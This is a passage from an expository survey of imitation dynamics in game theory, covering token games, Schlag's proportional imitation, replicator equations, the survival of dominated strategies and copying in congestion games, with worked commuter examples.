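| 1, 3, 4, 5 | A alternates, B and C make *a* | 3 | 4 |
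| 2, 3, 4, 6 | A alternates, B and C make *b* | 4 | 3 |

The play in which A alternates and the others copy is an imitation equilibrium, because A is the only optimiser and gets its favourite outcome. B and C change equipment with every batch, which Paul and Ramanujam describe as less profitable for them.

How much the small firms lose by copying depends on which Nash equilibrium is the benchmark. If A is indifferent among the smaller sets, all four rows of the table are Nash equilibria. This is because A cannot reach the full set while B and C stick to one product, and neither B nor C can reach a row it prefers by changing only its own choices. By copying, B loses its favourite outcome if the benchmark is everyone making *a*, but only its fourth choice if the benchmark is A alternating while the small firms make *b*.

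B and C may lose nothing by copying A, compared with what each would get by deviating alone. Paul and Ramanujam's formal rankings for B and C leave out the full set. If B alone stopped copying and stuck to *a*, play would settle on positions 1 to 5, a set that is not in the table either. C's case is similar. So if both firms rank the full set at least as high as the sets outside the table, copying A is a Nash equilibrium.

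When demand is high, all three firms prefer the full set. If B and C copy, each firm gets its favourite outcome, and the small firms also save the cost of studying the market. Paul and Ramanujam conclude that imitation is a viable strategy in this case.

In the story, demand changes over time, but the positions in the graph don't include it. B might want to copy A while demand is high and stick to one product while it is low, but a machine that reacts only to the firms' moves cannot do this. The model also doesn't account for how often a firm switches. A copier that changes product with every batch visits the same positions infinitely often as one that changes once in a thousand batches, although its equipment costs a thousand times as much. In Ramanujam's later model, players receive a payoff in every round and the long-run average determines the value of a play, but each payoff depends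 only on how many players choose each action in that round, so the cost of switching would still not be included.

### Copying within neighbourhoods

Everyone in the token game sees every move. Paul and Ramanujam (2011), in *Neighbourhood Structure in Large Games*, studied players who see only part of the population and all act at once in each round. Their example is the vegetable sellers who push carts around Indian towns. Each seller chooses where to set up based on who else is there and how well the sellers she knows about are doing. In every round, players play a game within their own neighbourhood, and they may also see some players elsewhere. In some versions, they can move to another neighbourhood.

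Paul and Ramanujam call a game stable if it ends either in a situation that no longer changes or in a simple cycle, like a seller who visits three markets in turn. They describe both kinds of stability with potentials, which are numbers assigned to the possible situations. When players' choices depend only on the current situation, the game always comes to rest if and only if there is a bounded potential that rises whenever the situation changes. If players can remember any amount of history, the potential may stay level or fall for a while, but as long as play has not settled, it must later exceed its current value, and it must eventually become constant.

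It would be hard to test whether a game settles with this theorem alone, because the proof constructs the potential from the tree of all possible plays after assuming that they settle. The theorem is more useful when somebody can guess a potential. Paul and Ramanujam do so for a game with two actions, in which a player earns the share of her neighbourhood that chose the same action as she did. Anyone who earns less than one half copies the highest earner she can see. Only players in a neighbourhood's minority ever switch, and they join its majority. The sum of the majorities' sizes therefore rises with every change, and it cannot exceed the number of players. With *m* neighbourhoods of at most *M* players each, the game settles within *mM* rounds.

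Play may settle at a state that is not a Nash equilibrium. Suppose that three people in a neighbourhood of five choose action 1, while the other two choose action 0 and earn 0.4 each. One of these two has a friend in another neighbourhood, where everybody chooses 0 and earns 1. She copies her friend and stays with 0, although she would earn 0.8 by switching. The commuters on the motorway were stuck because they saw nobody on the other road. She can see three neighbours earning more with action 1, but she is misled by her friend's success in a different neighbourhood.

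To specify types precisely, Paul and Ramanujam use a modal logic, a formal language that can refer to what was true in the previous round or will be true in the next. It can express a rule such as "if the highest earner I could see played *a*, I play *a* next". If such formulas specify every player's type, an algorithm can decide whether the game comes to rest. It may have to examine about 10¹⁵ situations for 50 players with two actions, even if nobody can move. *A Logical Study of the Improvement Graphs formed from Games*, a later thesis from the same institute, develops a richer logic of strategising in large games and proves it undecidable, so no algorithm can tell for every formula whether some finite game satisfies it.

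In a 2014 journal article, Paul and Ramanujam brought optimisers back into this setting. They proved that an algorithm can still compute, for a mixed population, how much worse off the imitators are than they would be with optimal strategies. They did not measure this loss in any actual population.

### What the optimisers have to know

The existence proof assumes that optimisers know every imitator's machine. White can plan her mate only if she is sure that Black will keep copying, and she can't tell from eight copied moves whether he will copy the ninth. In a game with thousands of players, the assumption is much harder to defend. Ramanujam later proposed a local equilibrium, in which each player responds only to the types she can see. She doesn't need to know everyone's strategy, but her own must be a best response to every combination of strategies that would look the same to her. He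 reports that some games have a local equilibrium but no Nash equilibrium, and others the reverse.

The token game also requires players to move in turn, whereas commuters all choose a road at about the same time. Paul and Ramanujam say that repeated games with simultaneous moves would be a natural setting for their questions, but that randomised strategies would suit such games better. In matching pennies, for example, a player loses every round if her opponent can predict her choices. Optimisers and imitators in the 2010 model never randomise, and the argument that play ends in a single cycle depends on this.

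Population shares are not part of the token game. Players rank sets of positions, and imitators, however many there are, affect the result only through the moves they make at their own positions. Paul and Ramanujam expect variety among imitators to prevent the herd behaviour that the economist Abhijit Banerjee described, but their theorems do not relate the outcome to the number of imitators of each kind. They say that adding the distribution of types to the model would be easy, but analysing the result would be considerably more complicated.

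## How imitation moves a large population

Evolutionary game theory tracks the share of the population playing each action as players copy one another, whereas token games track every player individually. How the shares change depends on the copying rule, so it helps to know which rule a sensible player would choose.

### Which copying rule should a player use?

Schlag (1996), in *Why Imitate, and if so, How?*, asks this question about players who know very little. A population repeatedly chooses among the same few actions. Each action pays a random amount between α and ω, the lowest and highest possible payoffs, with the same odds for every player. After each round, a player sees what one other player chose and earned, and remembers nothing from earlier rounds.

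A player cannot tell whether her situation rewards caution or risk. Schlag therefore looks for "improving" rules, which never lower her expected payoff from one round to the next, whatever the odds and whatever the others do. If everyone in a population uses an improving rule, the average expected payoff never falls.

The rule "never switch" passes this test trivially. Any improving rule that does switch must copy an action the player has seen. Suppose a player sees somebody using a different action and responds by trying a third one. Her own action and the one she saw might be equally good, while the third always yields a lower payoff, α. Trying it would then lower her expected payoff.

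Plain "imitate if better" fails the test. It can spread a bad gamble, as in the example with the rare loss of 100, and Schlag's counterexample shows that it can also eliminate a good one. Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 10. A safe action always pays 2, and a gamble pays 10 four times in ten and nothing otherwise, so the gamble pays 4 on average. But a safe player who looks at a gambler sees a better result 40 per cent of the time, while a gambler who looks at a safe player sees one 60 per cent of the time. More players therefore leave the gamble than join it, and a large population ends up playing the safe action.

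Now suppose players copy with a probability of one tenth of the payoff difference. A safe player who looks at a gambler switches to the gamble with probability 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, and a gambler who looks at a safe player switches to the safe option with probability 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. The net tendency to switch to the gamble is 0.2, one tenth of the difference between the two average payoffs.

Schlag proves that under any improving rule, the net pull between two actions must be proportional to their payoff difference, because players see single results but care about the average. Suppose the gamble above pays 10 with probability *q*. It is better than the safe 2 when *q* is above 0.2 and worse when *q* is below, so the net pull must change direction at 0.2. At that probability, players see one 10 for every four 0s, so a 10 must attract four times as strongly as a 0 repels. Their differences from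 2, which are 8 and 2, have the same ratio. Repeating the argument for all other payoffs leaves only proportional rules.

Since a probability cannot exceed one, no improving rule can have a rate above 1/(ω − α). Several rules reach this rate, including one under which players ignore the other player's payoff and are more likely to copy her when their own payoff is lower. Proportional imitation is the only one of these rules under which players never copy a worse result, and it also makes them switch least often.

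The guarantee can make good actions spread slowly. If a loss of 100 is possible and gains never exceed 2, a player who sees a colleague earning 1 more copies her less than one time in a hundred. The guarantee also holds only for players who see one other person. When players see two others, no rule is best in every situation, although Schlag's *Which one should I imitate?* arrives at a variant of proportional imitation. If players could see each action's average payoff instead of single results, "imitate if better" would be the best rule.

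### Deriving the replicator equation

Suppose that everybody in a very large population uses proportional imitation. Let *xᵢ* be the share of players on action *i*, *uᵢ* its payoff, *ū* the average payoff and *κ* the rate in the copying rule. The derivation takes four steps, and *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics* (Falniowski and Mertikopoulos, 2024) gives it in full.

1. A player on action *i* who looks at a random player sees somebody on *j* with probability *xⱼ*.
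2. If *j* pays more, she copies with probability *κ*(*uⱼ* − *uᵢ*). The part of the population that moves from *i* to *j* in one round is then *κxᵢxⱼ*(*uⱼ* − *uᵢ*).
3. Between any two actions, players move only towards the better one. So the net gain of *i* from *j* is *κxᵢxⱼ*(*uᵢ* − *uⱼ*), which is negative if *j* pays more.
4. Adding this up over all actions *j* gives *κxᵢ*(*uᵢ* − *ū*), because the shares add up to one and the sum of *xⱼuⱼ* is the average payoff.

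Dividing by *xᵢ* shows that an action's share grows at a rate proportional to its payoff minus the population average. When rounds are very short, and with time measured in units that absorb *κ*, this becomes the replicator equation:

d*xᵢ*/d*t* = *xᵢ*(*uᵢ* − *ū*).

Suppose 200 of the thousand commuters are on the motorway, which then takes 18 minutes against 30 on the country road. Travel times lie between 10 and 50 minutes, so Schlag's fastest rate is one fortieth per minute saved. Of the 800 drivers on the country road, about 160 talk to a motorway driver, and each of these switches with probability 12/40 = 0.3. About 48 therefore switch, and about 248 drivers take the motorway the next day. The formula gives the same result, since the average trip takes 27.6 minutes, a motorway trip is 9.6 minutes shorter, and 9.6/40 is a growth rate of 24 per cent.

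Other copying rules give other equations. Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003) note in *Evolutionary game dynamics* that if players always copy anyone whose action has a higher average payoff, an action spreads when its payoff is above the population median, rather than the mean as in the replicator equation.

The equation describes an infinite population. Schlag proves that a finite population, if large enough, stays close to the predicted path for any fixed number of rounds, but its behavior in the very long run may differ. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) derives replicator equations for a game between citizens, who may commit crimes, and inspectors. In its finite populations, pure copying must eventually lead all citizens to make the same choice, so the equations can only describe what happens before that. The commuters can avoid this outcome,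 because at an exactly even split nobody has a faster trip to copy.

The derivation also assumes that an action gives the same payoff to everyone who takes it. When payoffs differ between players, copying can leave a player worse off, as happened to the commuter who copied a driver living beside the motorway entrance. *The Cooperation Ceiling* (2026) finds the same problem in Fermi imitation, a common rule under which a player compares payoffs with one randomly chosen player and copies that player with a probability that depends smoothly on the difference.

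### When everyone revises at once

Falniowski and Mertikopoulos asked whether it matters that real rounds take time. They studied games like the commuters' with two actions, where each action gives a lower payoff the more people choose it. Under the replicator equation, the population in such a game always reaches the equilibrium.

In discrete rounds, imitation may overshoot the equilibrium. Suppose the commuters are sure to copy anyone who saved five minutes, and copy with probability 0.4 when the saving is two. With 450 drivers on the motorway, the trip takes 28 minutes, two fewer than on the country road. About 248 of the 550 country-road drivers talk to a motorway driver and about 99 of them switch, so the next day 549 drivers are on the motorway. The day after, the number falls back to about 450. If drivers react more strongly than this, the swings grow.

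Falniowski and Mertikopoulos proved that this can happen when between one third and two thirds of the population choose each action in equilibrium. When the equilibrium is more lopsided than that, the population always converges. If the equilibrium shares are between about 44 and 56 per cent, strong enough reactions produce chaos, where populations that start almost alike repeatedly drift apart and come back together. *The emergence of chaos in population game dynamics induced by comparisons* (2024) covers chaos under payoff comparison more generally.

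Schlag's imitators don't produce this instability or chaos, because their rate limit keeps reactions in these games to at most a quarter of the strength at which the equilibrium becomes unstable. In the commuters' town, where only a 40-minute saving makes a driver certain to copy, reactions are an eighth of that strength. In the chaotic range, the formula also gives some players a probability of copying above one, so people who look at one colleague per round could not follow it. The result is a reason for caution in using the equation where players revise at the same time and react sharply, but it isn't evidence that ordinary copying is chaotic.

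### Rest points, equilibria and evolutionary stability

Under the replicator equation, an action's share of the population stops changing when nobody uses it or its payoff equals the average. A state is therefore a rest point if all the actions in use have the same payoff. This holds in every Nash equilibrium. It also holds when every commuter takes the motorway, even if another route would be faster, because the equation puts no condition on the payoffs of unused actions.

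As the explorer on the country road showed, a rest point that is not a Nash equilibrium cannot be stable. Moving away from such a point takes time, though. Under Schlag's fastest rate, the country road's share at first grows by almost 50 per cent a day. The formula predicts about 100 drivers on it after twelve days and 440 after three weeks. Hofbauer and Sigmund add that if all actions are in use at the start and the shares converge, they converge to a Nash equilibrium. An equilibrium in which everybody has a single, strictly best choice always attracts nearby states.

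The biological concept of evolutionary stability gives a more general test. A state is evolutionarily stable if any small group that behaves differently does worse than the rest and dies out. When a state involves several actions, this means that after any small disturbance, a group split in the original proportions would do better on average than the population as a whole. The commuters' even split passes this test. For example, when 600 drivers take the motorway, that route takes 34 minutes and the average trip across both roads takes 32.4 minutes, but a group split evenly between the roads would average 32 minutes.

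Under the replicator equation, an evolutionarily stable state attracts all nearby states. If every action is in use in the stable state, as on the commuters' roads, it attracts every state in which all actions have some users. A state can also attract all nearby states without being evolutionarily stable.

### Rock-paper-scissors

In some games, a population of imitators never settles. Suppose players meet at random to play rock-paper-scissors, with a payoff of *w* for a win, −*l* for a loss and 0 for a tie. In the only Nash equilibrium, a third of the population plays each action. Rock's average payoff is *w* times the share of players choosing scissors minus *l* times the share choosing paper, and similarly for the other two actions.

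Multiplying the three shares together shows what the population does. The product is largest at the equilibrium and zero when any action has died out. Its growth rate is the sum of the three growth rates, which works out as

(*w* − *l*)(1 − 3*Q*),

where *Q* is the sum of the shares multiplied in pairs. *Q* equals one third at the equilibrium and is smaller everywhere else, so the bracket with *Q* is positive away from equilibrium and everything depends on *w* and *l*.

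- If a win pays more than a loss costs, the product rises and the population spirals in to the equilibrium.
- If they are equal, the product never changes and the population circles forever. Starting from 50 per cent rock and 25 per cent each of the others, every action's share keeps swinging between 50 and about 19 per cent.
- If a loss costs more, the product shrinks towards zero. The population spirals outwards, until nearly everyone plays rock, then nearly everyone paper, then nearly everyone scissors, with each phase lasting longer than the one before.

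The middle case is also unstable when players revise in rounds. Each round multiplies the product of the shares by (1 + *a*)(1 + *b*)(1 + *c*), where the three growth rates *a*, *b* and *c* add up to zero. This factor is less than one unless all three rates are zero, so the product shrinks and the circles slowly widen.

Populations can cycle even without imitation. Hofbauer and Sigmund also describe optimisers who switch to the best response a few at a time. When a loss lowers a player's payoff more than a win raises it, these optimisers settle into a triangular loop around the equilibrium. The imitators' strategy shares, averaged over time, trace out the same triangle. More generally, Hofbauer and Sigmund show that every reasonable way of adjusting fails to reach a Nash equilibrium in some games.

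### Does copying remove bad actions?

Under the replicator equation, copying drives out strictly dominated actions even if the population cycles or otherwise never reaches an equilibrium. An action is strictly dominated if another action pays more whatever everyone else does. Each action's share grows at a proportional rate equal to its payoff minus the population average, so the ratio of the dominated share to the dominating share shrinks at a proportional rate equal to the difference between their payoffs. If the dominated action always pays 0.1 less, the ratio halves about every seven units of time.

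This argument works for any rule under which better-paid actions always have higher growth rates. An action can also be worse than a coin toss between two others, even if neither always beats it, and some of these rules let such an action survive. Suppose two actions take turns paying 0 and 10 as the population cycles, and a third always pays 4. The coin toss is worth 5. But if copying responds to the square root of payoffs, the third action can survive, because its square root is always 2 while those of the other two average about 1.6. Hofbauer and Weibull (1996), in *Evolutionary Selection against Dominated Strategies*, showed that a condition they call convex monotonicity is sufficient and essentially necessary for removing all strictly dominated actions. For rules that respond to a function of payoffs, as in this example, the condition means that the response must not flatten out as payoffs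 rise.

#### Rules that discover unused actions

If players sometimes pick an action from the full list of possibilities, whether or not they have seen anyone use it, the population no longer gets stuck in states like the all-motorway one. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2011), in *Survival of dominated strategies under evolutionary dynamics*, proved that this can also let dominated actions survive. Their theorem covers every rule that responds continuously to payoffs, tends to favour actions with higher payoffs, comes to rest only at Nash equilibria and leads players to adopt unused actions when these are best. For each such rule, there is a game in which a strictly dominated action survives from most starting points.

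The example begins with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a loss lowers a player's payoff by more than a win raises it, so the population keeps cycling. It then adds a fourth action, a twin of scissors that always earns exactly the same. Players who choose from a list consider the twin as often as scissors, however few people use it, so the rarer of the two grows proportionally faster and their shares become equal. Finally, the example lowers the twin's payoff by a small amount *d*. Scissors now dominates the twin, but a small change in payoffs can shift the cycle only a little, so the twin stays in use.

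The twin survives only because play keeps cycling. When most players are on paper, scissors earns about 1 and a twin with *d* = 0.1 earns about 0.9. A paper player who considers the twin gains 0.9 by switching, while a twin player who considers scissors gains only 0.1. If the probability of switching is proportional to the gain, the paper player is nine times as likely to switch. The twin keeps losing players to scissors, but each turn of the cycle brings new ones. If play settled down, it would settle at a Nash equilibrium, and the twin would disappear.

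Hofbauer and Sandholm computed the highest *d* at which the twin's share keeps returning to a given level when a win is worth 1 and a loss is worth −2. The table gives their results for players who compare a listed action's payoff with their own and for players who compare it with the population average.

| Share the twin keeps reaching | Compare with own payoff | Compare with average |
|---|---|---|
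| 10 per cent | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| 5 per cent | 0.47 | 0.19 |
| 1 per cent | 0.66 | 0.22 |

These are large handicaps in a game where a win is worth 1. The twin can also survive if players only occasionally choose from the list. In one example, it survives under a mixture of nine tenths proportional imitation and one tenth choosing from the list.

Hofbauer and Sandholm accept that players will stop using an action once they notice that it is dominated by another. But they doubt that players in large, complicated games always notice, since that requires knowing the payoffs of both actions in every situation.

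#### Copying rules that favour rare or common actions

Mertikopoulos and Viossat (2022) argue in *Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics* that pure copying eliminates dominated strategies because of an assumption about whom people copy. Hofbauer and Sandholm's result had seemed to leave copying reliable for this purpose, since a player who only copies never picks the twin from a list of actions. Standard models assume that a player meets one person at random, so an action's chance of being considered equals its share of the population. That chance can differ from the share when a player meets several people.

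Suppose a player meets five people, of whom one uses action 1, two use action 2 and two use action 3. If she picks one of the five people at random, she considers action 1 with probability one fifth. If she instead picks at random from the list of actions she has seen, the probability rises to one third, so this rule favours rare actions. If she considers only the most common actions she sees, she considers only actions 2 and 3, which favours common actions. A player who wants reassurance looks for alternatives only when nobody she meets uses her own action. This also favours common actions, because people who use a common action nearly always meet someone else who uses it.

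A two-action example shows how a bad action can benefit. Action 1 always pays 1 and action 2 always pays 0.8. A player who revises looks for someone using the other action, and tries a second time if the first person she meets uses the same action as she does. If she finds someone, she copies that person with a probability proportional to their payoff, regardless of her own. The example has 900 players, 600 on action 1 and 300 on action 2, who all revise at once, and the probability of copying equals the payoff.

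- A player on action 1 finds somebody on action 2 with probability 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/3 = 5/9. So 333 of the 600 do, and 80 per cent of them, or 267, switch.
- A player on action 2 finds somebody on action 1 with probability 2/3 + 1/3 × 2/3 = 8/9. So 267 of the 300 do, and all of them switch.

As many people switch to the worse action as leave it, so its share of the population stays at a third. People on the more common action need their second try more often, which gives the rarer, worse action extra chances to gain players. Without second tries, the worse action would lose players every round and die out. In this example, it survives as long as its payoff is more than half that of the better action.

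These players may seem careless, since they give up an action that pays 1 for one that pays 0.8. If they compared payoffs and moved only to better actions, nobody would switch to action 2, and it would vanish. Mertikopoulos and Viossat therefore prove a second result for copiers who do compare payoffs. Here the dominated action survives only if the population keeps cycling, for the same reason as in Hofbauer and Sandholm's game, which they reuse with a specially designed cycle. If the copying rule favours rare actions, nearly half the population can keep playing the dominated action. If it favours common ones, nearly everybody can, provided that more players start on the dominated action than on its better twin.

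Those extreme shares require a carefully chosen game and a tiny payoff disadvantage. But the twin also survives in Mertikopoulos and Viossat's simulations of ordinary rock-paper-scissors, where its payoff is 0.04 or 0.08 lower than that of scissors and players make up to four attempts to meet someone using a different action before comparing payoffs. Their preliminary simulations suggest that when players list the actions they have seen, and each meets only a few others, dominated actions do less well than under Hofbauer and Sandholm's rules.

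## Imitation in congestion games

Imitators who revise gradually can cycle forever in rock-paper-scissors, but not when commuters choose between two roads. The commuters are playing a congestion game, in which players share resources such as roads or servers, and the cost of using each resource depends only on how many players use it. A player's cost is the total for all the resources she uses, such as the combined travel time on the three roads of a driver's route. Players slow one another, but their interests partly align. Cycling is impossible because a single number, called the potential, falls whenever one player switches to lower her own cost.

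### The potential

Robert Rosenthal discovered this number in 1973. To calculate it, imagine that the drivers on each road arrive one after another, and write down each driver's travel time given only those who came before her. The potential is the sum of these times over all roads. On the motorway the first driver contributes 10.04 minutes, the second 10.08 and so on, while every driver on the country road contributes 30. With *k* of the thousand drivers on the motorway, the potential is

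30,000 − 20*k* + 0.02*k*(*k* + 1).

| Drivers on the motorway | Potential | Total travel time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| 250 | 26,255 | 27,500 |
| 400 | 25,208 | 28,400 |
| 500 | 25,010 | 30,000 |
| 600 | 25,212 | 32,400 |
| 1,000 | 30,020 | 50,000 |

Suppose 400 drivers are on the motorway and one more joins them from the country road. Her trip shortens from 30 minutes to 26.04, and the potential falls by the same 3.96, because she removes a 30 from one sum and adds 26.04 to the other. Like the total in the beach example, the potential can't keep moving in one direction forever, so if drivers switch one at a time, and only when it shortens their trip, they must end up at a Nash equilibrium. The equilibria here have 499 or 500 drivers on the motorway, where the potential is lowest.

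The potential differs from total travel time, which is lowest with 250 drivers on the motorway. In equilibrium, the town's drivers together spend 2,500 more minutes on the road each morning than this minimum.

*Last-Iterate Equilibrium Learning in Symmetric Congestion Games under Semi-Bandit Feedback* (2026) recalls a classic result that any finite game with an exact potential is equivalent to a congestion game.

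### Copying all at once

Rosenthal's argument needs players to move one at a time. Ackermann, Fischer and colleagues (2008), in *Concurrent Imitation Dynamics in Congestion Games*, designed a copying rule that works when everybody moves together. In each round, every player picks another player at random and works out how long that player's route would take if she alone joined it. She ignores savings of ν or less, where ν is roughly the delay that one extra user adds to a nearly empty route (2.4 seconds for the commuters). If she would save more, she switches with probability

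(λ/*d*) × (the fraction of her travel time she would save).

Here λ is a small constant, and *d* is an upper bound on the elasticity of travel times, which is the percentage by which a road's travel time rises when its traffic grows by one per cent. For the commuters *d* can be 1. If travel time grew with the fourth power of traffic, *d* would be 4.

Suppose λ = 1 and 400 drivers start on the motorway. About 240 of the 600 country-road drivers pick a motorway driver. Each of them would save 13.2 per cent by switching, so about 32 switch. If each had moved alone, the potential would have fallen by 3.96 per driver, or 126.7 in total. But they slow each other down, which reduces the fall by 19.8 to 106.9. If all 240 had switched, the motorway would have had 640 drivers and the potential would have risen to 25,405.

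Ackermann and colleagues prove that under their rule, the slowing caused by newcomers never cancels more than half of the expected gain. A player finds a road only by picking one of its users, so the expected number of newcomers is proportional to the number of players already there. If each newcomer would save 13 per cent, traffic grows by at most 0.13λ/*d* of its current level, and the road slows by at most roughly 0.13λ, which is a small part of the 13 per cent when λ is small. The argument is weakest on a nearly empty road, where a few chance arrivals can make a big difference, and the threshold ν covers that case.

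The proof's bounds require λ to be about one in a million. With λ that small, the first of the 600 commuters would take more than eighty years to switch. The bounds are loose, so a much larger λ may well work, but the theorem does not show how large λ can be.

Some damping is necessary, though. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) studies learners on two identical roads whose travel time is the *p*-th power of their traffic share. The even split is stable only if a measure of how strongly the population reacts stays below 2^(*p*+1)/*p*. Otherwise traffic can settle into a pattern whose average travel time is 2^*p* times the minimum (16 times for *p* = 4).

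### Where copying stops, and how soon

Ackermann and colleagues call a state imitation-stable if no player can save more than ν by copying another player. Such a state is an approximate equilibrium of the game restricted to the routes in use. In the commuter example, the imitation-stable states are those with 498 to 501 drivers on the motorway and the two in which everyone takes the same road.

Reaching such a state exactly can take a very long time. When only one player can still improve, she has to pick the right colleague to imitate and then act on a tiny saving. In the commuter example, the upper bound on the expected time grows with the fourth power of the number of drivers.

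Getting close is much faster. Suppose it is enough that at most a fraction δ of players have travel times more than a fraction ε (plus ν) away from the average. The expected number of rounds is then at most a constant times

(*d*/(ε²δ)) × log(starting potential/lowest potential).

In general, the bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of players. For the commuters, it doesn't grow at all, because the ratio of potentials is never more than about 1.2, whether the town has a thousand drivers or a million. Halving ε quadruples the bound, and halving δ doubles it.

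However, players can be close to the average and far from a best response. If 10 commuters use the motorway, their trip takes 10.4 minutes and the average trip takes 29.8 minutes. The other 990 are within one per cent of the average, so the state is approximately stable for δ = 0.02, although each of them could save almost 20 minutes by switching. The fast result means that few players are doing unusually well or badly, but an excellent route may still be almost empty.

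Satisfying every player takes longer. Suppose a thousand drivers share 500 identical roads, with three drivers on one road, one on another and two on each of the rest. Only the three drivers on the busiest road can gain by switching, and only if one of them picks the lone driver from 999 others to imitate. Even if they were sure to switch after picking her, this would take about 333 days on average, with each of them picking one driver a day. The wait grows in proportion to the number of drivers.

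Reaching a stable state can take even longer when players move one at a time. Ackermann and colleagues construct networks of overlapping routes on which every sequence of single imitations that ends in a stable state is exponentially long. They use three copies of each player and keep one permanently on each of her two options, so the third always has someone to imitate.

### Losing a road and finding it again

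Copying can also leave a road permanently empty. If all its users leave in the same round and nobody joins, no one is left to copy. Ackermann and colleagues prove that this is very unlikely in a large population if the roads are parallel and take no time when empty, and players start on random roads. The probability of losing any road within a number of rounds polynomial in *n* is then exponentially small in *n*. This is because a road with few users is fast, so once its traffic is low enough, the expected number of arrivals is at least twice the expected number of departures.

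This theorem doesn't cover the commuters' roads, because even an empty motorway takes ten minutes. Where the theorem applies and travel times are proportional to traffic, the expected average travel time once copying stops is at most about three times the lowest possible, provided the best arrangement puts enough drivers on every road. In the later journal version, Ackermann, Berenbrink and colleagues conjecture that a constant bound holds for parallel roads without this condition on the best arrangement.

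To guarantee a Nash equilibrium, they let players explore. In each round a player tosses a coin. On heads she copies as before, and on tails she picks a route from the full list, whether or not anyone uses it. Exploration needs stronger damping, because the number of newcomers no longer depends on how many users a road already has, and an empty road could fill up overnight. The probability of switching therefore includes an extra factor,

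(number of routes × shortest travel time with one user)/(steepest slope × number of players),

whenever this is below one. For the commuters it is 2 × 10.04/(0.04 × 1,000), or about one half. If the motorway took no time when empty, it would be 0.002.

Suppose all thousand commuters are on the motorway and λ is 0.1. About 500 of them explore, and half of these consider the country road, which would save each of them 40 per cent of her time. About five switch on the first day, and others can then copy them. The combined rule takes at most about twice as long as copying alone to get close to the average. It eventually reaches a Nash equilibrium, though the last stage can again be very slow. Ackermann and colleagues add that information about unused routes may be hard to get, so players should explore rarely.

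Copying has an advantage over exploration when there are many routes. A player who explores will mostly find bad routes, while the routes other players use have already passed some sort of test.

### Copying in very large populations

In Ackermann and colleagues' model, players have to estimate what a road's travel time would be after they join it. In *On imitation dynamics in potential population games*, Zino, Como and Fagnani assume players know less. A player meets another at random and needs to know only their two actions and the difference between the payoffs. She may sometimes copy someone who earns less. The only condition is that, for any two actions, players using the worse one copy the better one more readily than players using the better one copy the worse.

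They work with payoffs instead of costs, so their potential rises. In a continuum of players with share *x* on the motorway, its rate of increase is

*x*(1 − *x*)(*r*_A − *r*_B)(*f*_BA − *f*_AB),

where *r*_A and *r*_B are the payoffs of the two roads and *f*_BA is the rate at which a driver on B copies a driver on A whom she meets. The last two brackets always have the same sign, so the potential rises until the payoffs are equal or one road is empty. With more actions, the same holds for every pair.

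The potential also prevents a population that uses both roads from approaching a bad rest point such as the all-motorway state, because the potential is higher at every nearby state where somebody uses the country road. Zino and colleagues conclude that, in any game with a potential, a population that starts with all actions in use approaches the set of Nash equilibria. When roads slow down with traffic, there is only one equilibrium. Other games with a potential may have several, as the Stag Hunt does, and the starting shares then determine which one the population approaches.

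#### How long a finite population stays

*On stochastic imitation dynamics in large-scale networks* (Zino, Como and Fagnani, 2018) studies finite populations in which players always have some chance of copying whomever they meet, even someone worse off. Like the citizens in the inspection game, these players must all eventually choose the same action.

However, Zino and colleagues prove that, with probability approaching one as the number of players *n* grows, a population that starts with a sizeable share on every action takes at least *e*^(*Cn*) units of time to reach that point, for some positive constant *C*. Doubling the population squares this bound. Until then, the population spends nearly all its time close to evolutionarily stable states. The theorem assumes that no single-action state is evolutionarily stable, which is true of the commuters.

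Chance can improve the outcome. In one example, the first of two actions has the higher payoff whenever less than three quarters of the population use it, except at exactly one quarter, where the payoffs are equal. They are also equal at three quarters. A continuum that starts below one quarter gets stuck at one quarter. In simulations with 2,500 and 25,000 players, random fluctuations soon carried the population past that point to three quarters, where it stayed for the rest of the run. The proof bounds the time the population spends near such unstable points by a multiple of *n* log *n*.

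#### Who meets whom

These proofs assume that any player can meet any other. Zino and colleagues also simulated 5,000 players on a random network, where each had about a hundred contacts, and 5,041 players on a square grid. Both populations behaved much as the theorem predicts, though one game on two networks is limited evidence.

In *Imitation dynamics in population games on community networks*, Como, Fagnani and Zino (2020) proved that a population divided into communities still approaches equilibrium if the game has a potential, contact works equally in both directions, links connect all communities, and every action is in use both at the start and in every equilibrium.

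They tested this on three roads whose costs are 2, 4 and 6 times their traffic shares. In equilibrium the shares are 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11. Two communities, with 70 and 30 per cent of the population, together reached these shares although players had much less contact across communities than within them. Under proportional imitation, the communities ended up using the roads in different proportions, because copying stops once all roads cost the same. When players also copied others who did equally well, the proportions became the same.

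The result can fail when influence runs only one way. Suppose one action always has a payoff of 1 and another always has a payoff of 0, and players copy the better action twice as readily as the worse. Suppose also that everyone in the larger community uses the worse action, and that the smaller community observes the larger one but the larger does not observe the smaller. With the contact rates that Como and colleagues use, 47 per cent of the smaller community keep using the worse action forever.

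### Why everyone needs the same costs

A potential adds up the costs of roads, so each road must have one cost at each level of traffic. If drivers experience the same road differently, it may have no single cost. *On the Convergence Time of the Best Response Dynamics in Player-specific Congestion Games* (Ackermann and Röglin, 2008) describes games in which players sit in a circle and each shares one road with each neighbour. The smallest version has three drivers and roads P, Q and R. Driver 1 prefers P and falls back on Q, driver 2 prefers Q and falls back on R, and driver 3 prefers R and falls back on P. Suppose a driver's favourite road takes her 10 minutes alone and 40 shared, and her fallback takes 20 alone and 30 shared. Drivers 1 and 3 start on P, and driver 2 starts on Q.

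| Driver who moves | From | To | Her time before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P | Q | 40, 30 |
| 3 | P | R | 20, 10 |
| 2 | Q | R | 40, 30 |
| 1 | Q | P | 20, 10 |
| 3 | R | P | 40, 30 |
| 2 | R | Q | 20, 10 |

Each move is a best response, and after six moves every driver is back where she started. The game therefore has no potential, since a potential would fall with each move and could not return to its original value. The game still has an equilibrium, in which every driver takes her favourite road. Ackermann and Röglin show that if a random driver moves each time, the number of steps that circles like this one take to reach equilibrium grows at most with the square of the number of players. They conjecture that some other games with differing costs take far longer.

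These drivers calculate. Large populations of imitators with different payoffs need their own analysis, which Aghaeeyan and Ramazi provide for two actions.

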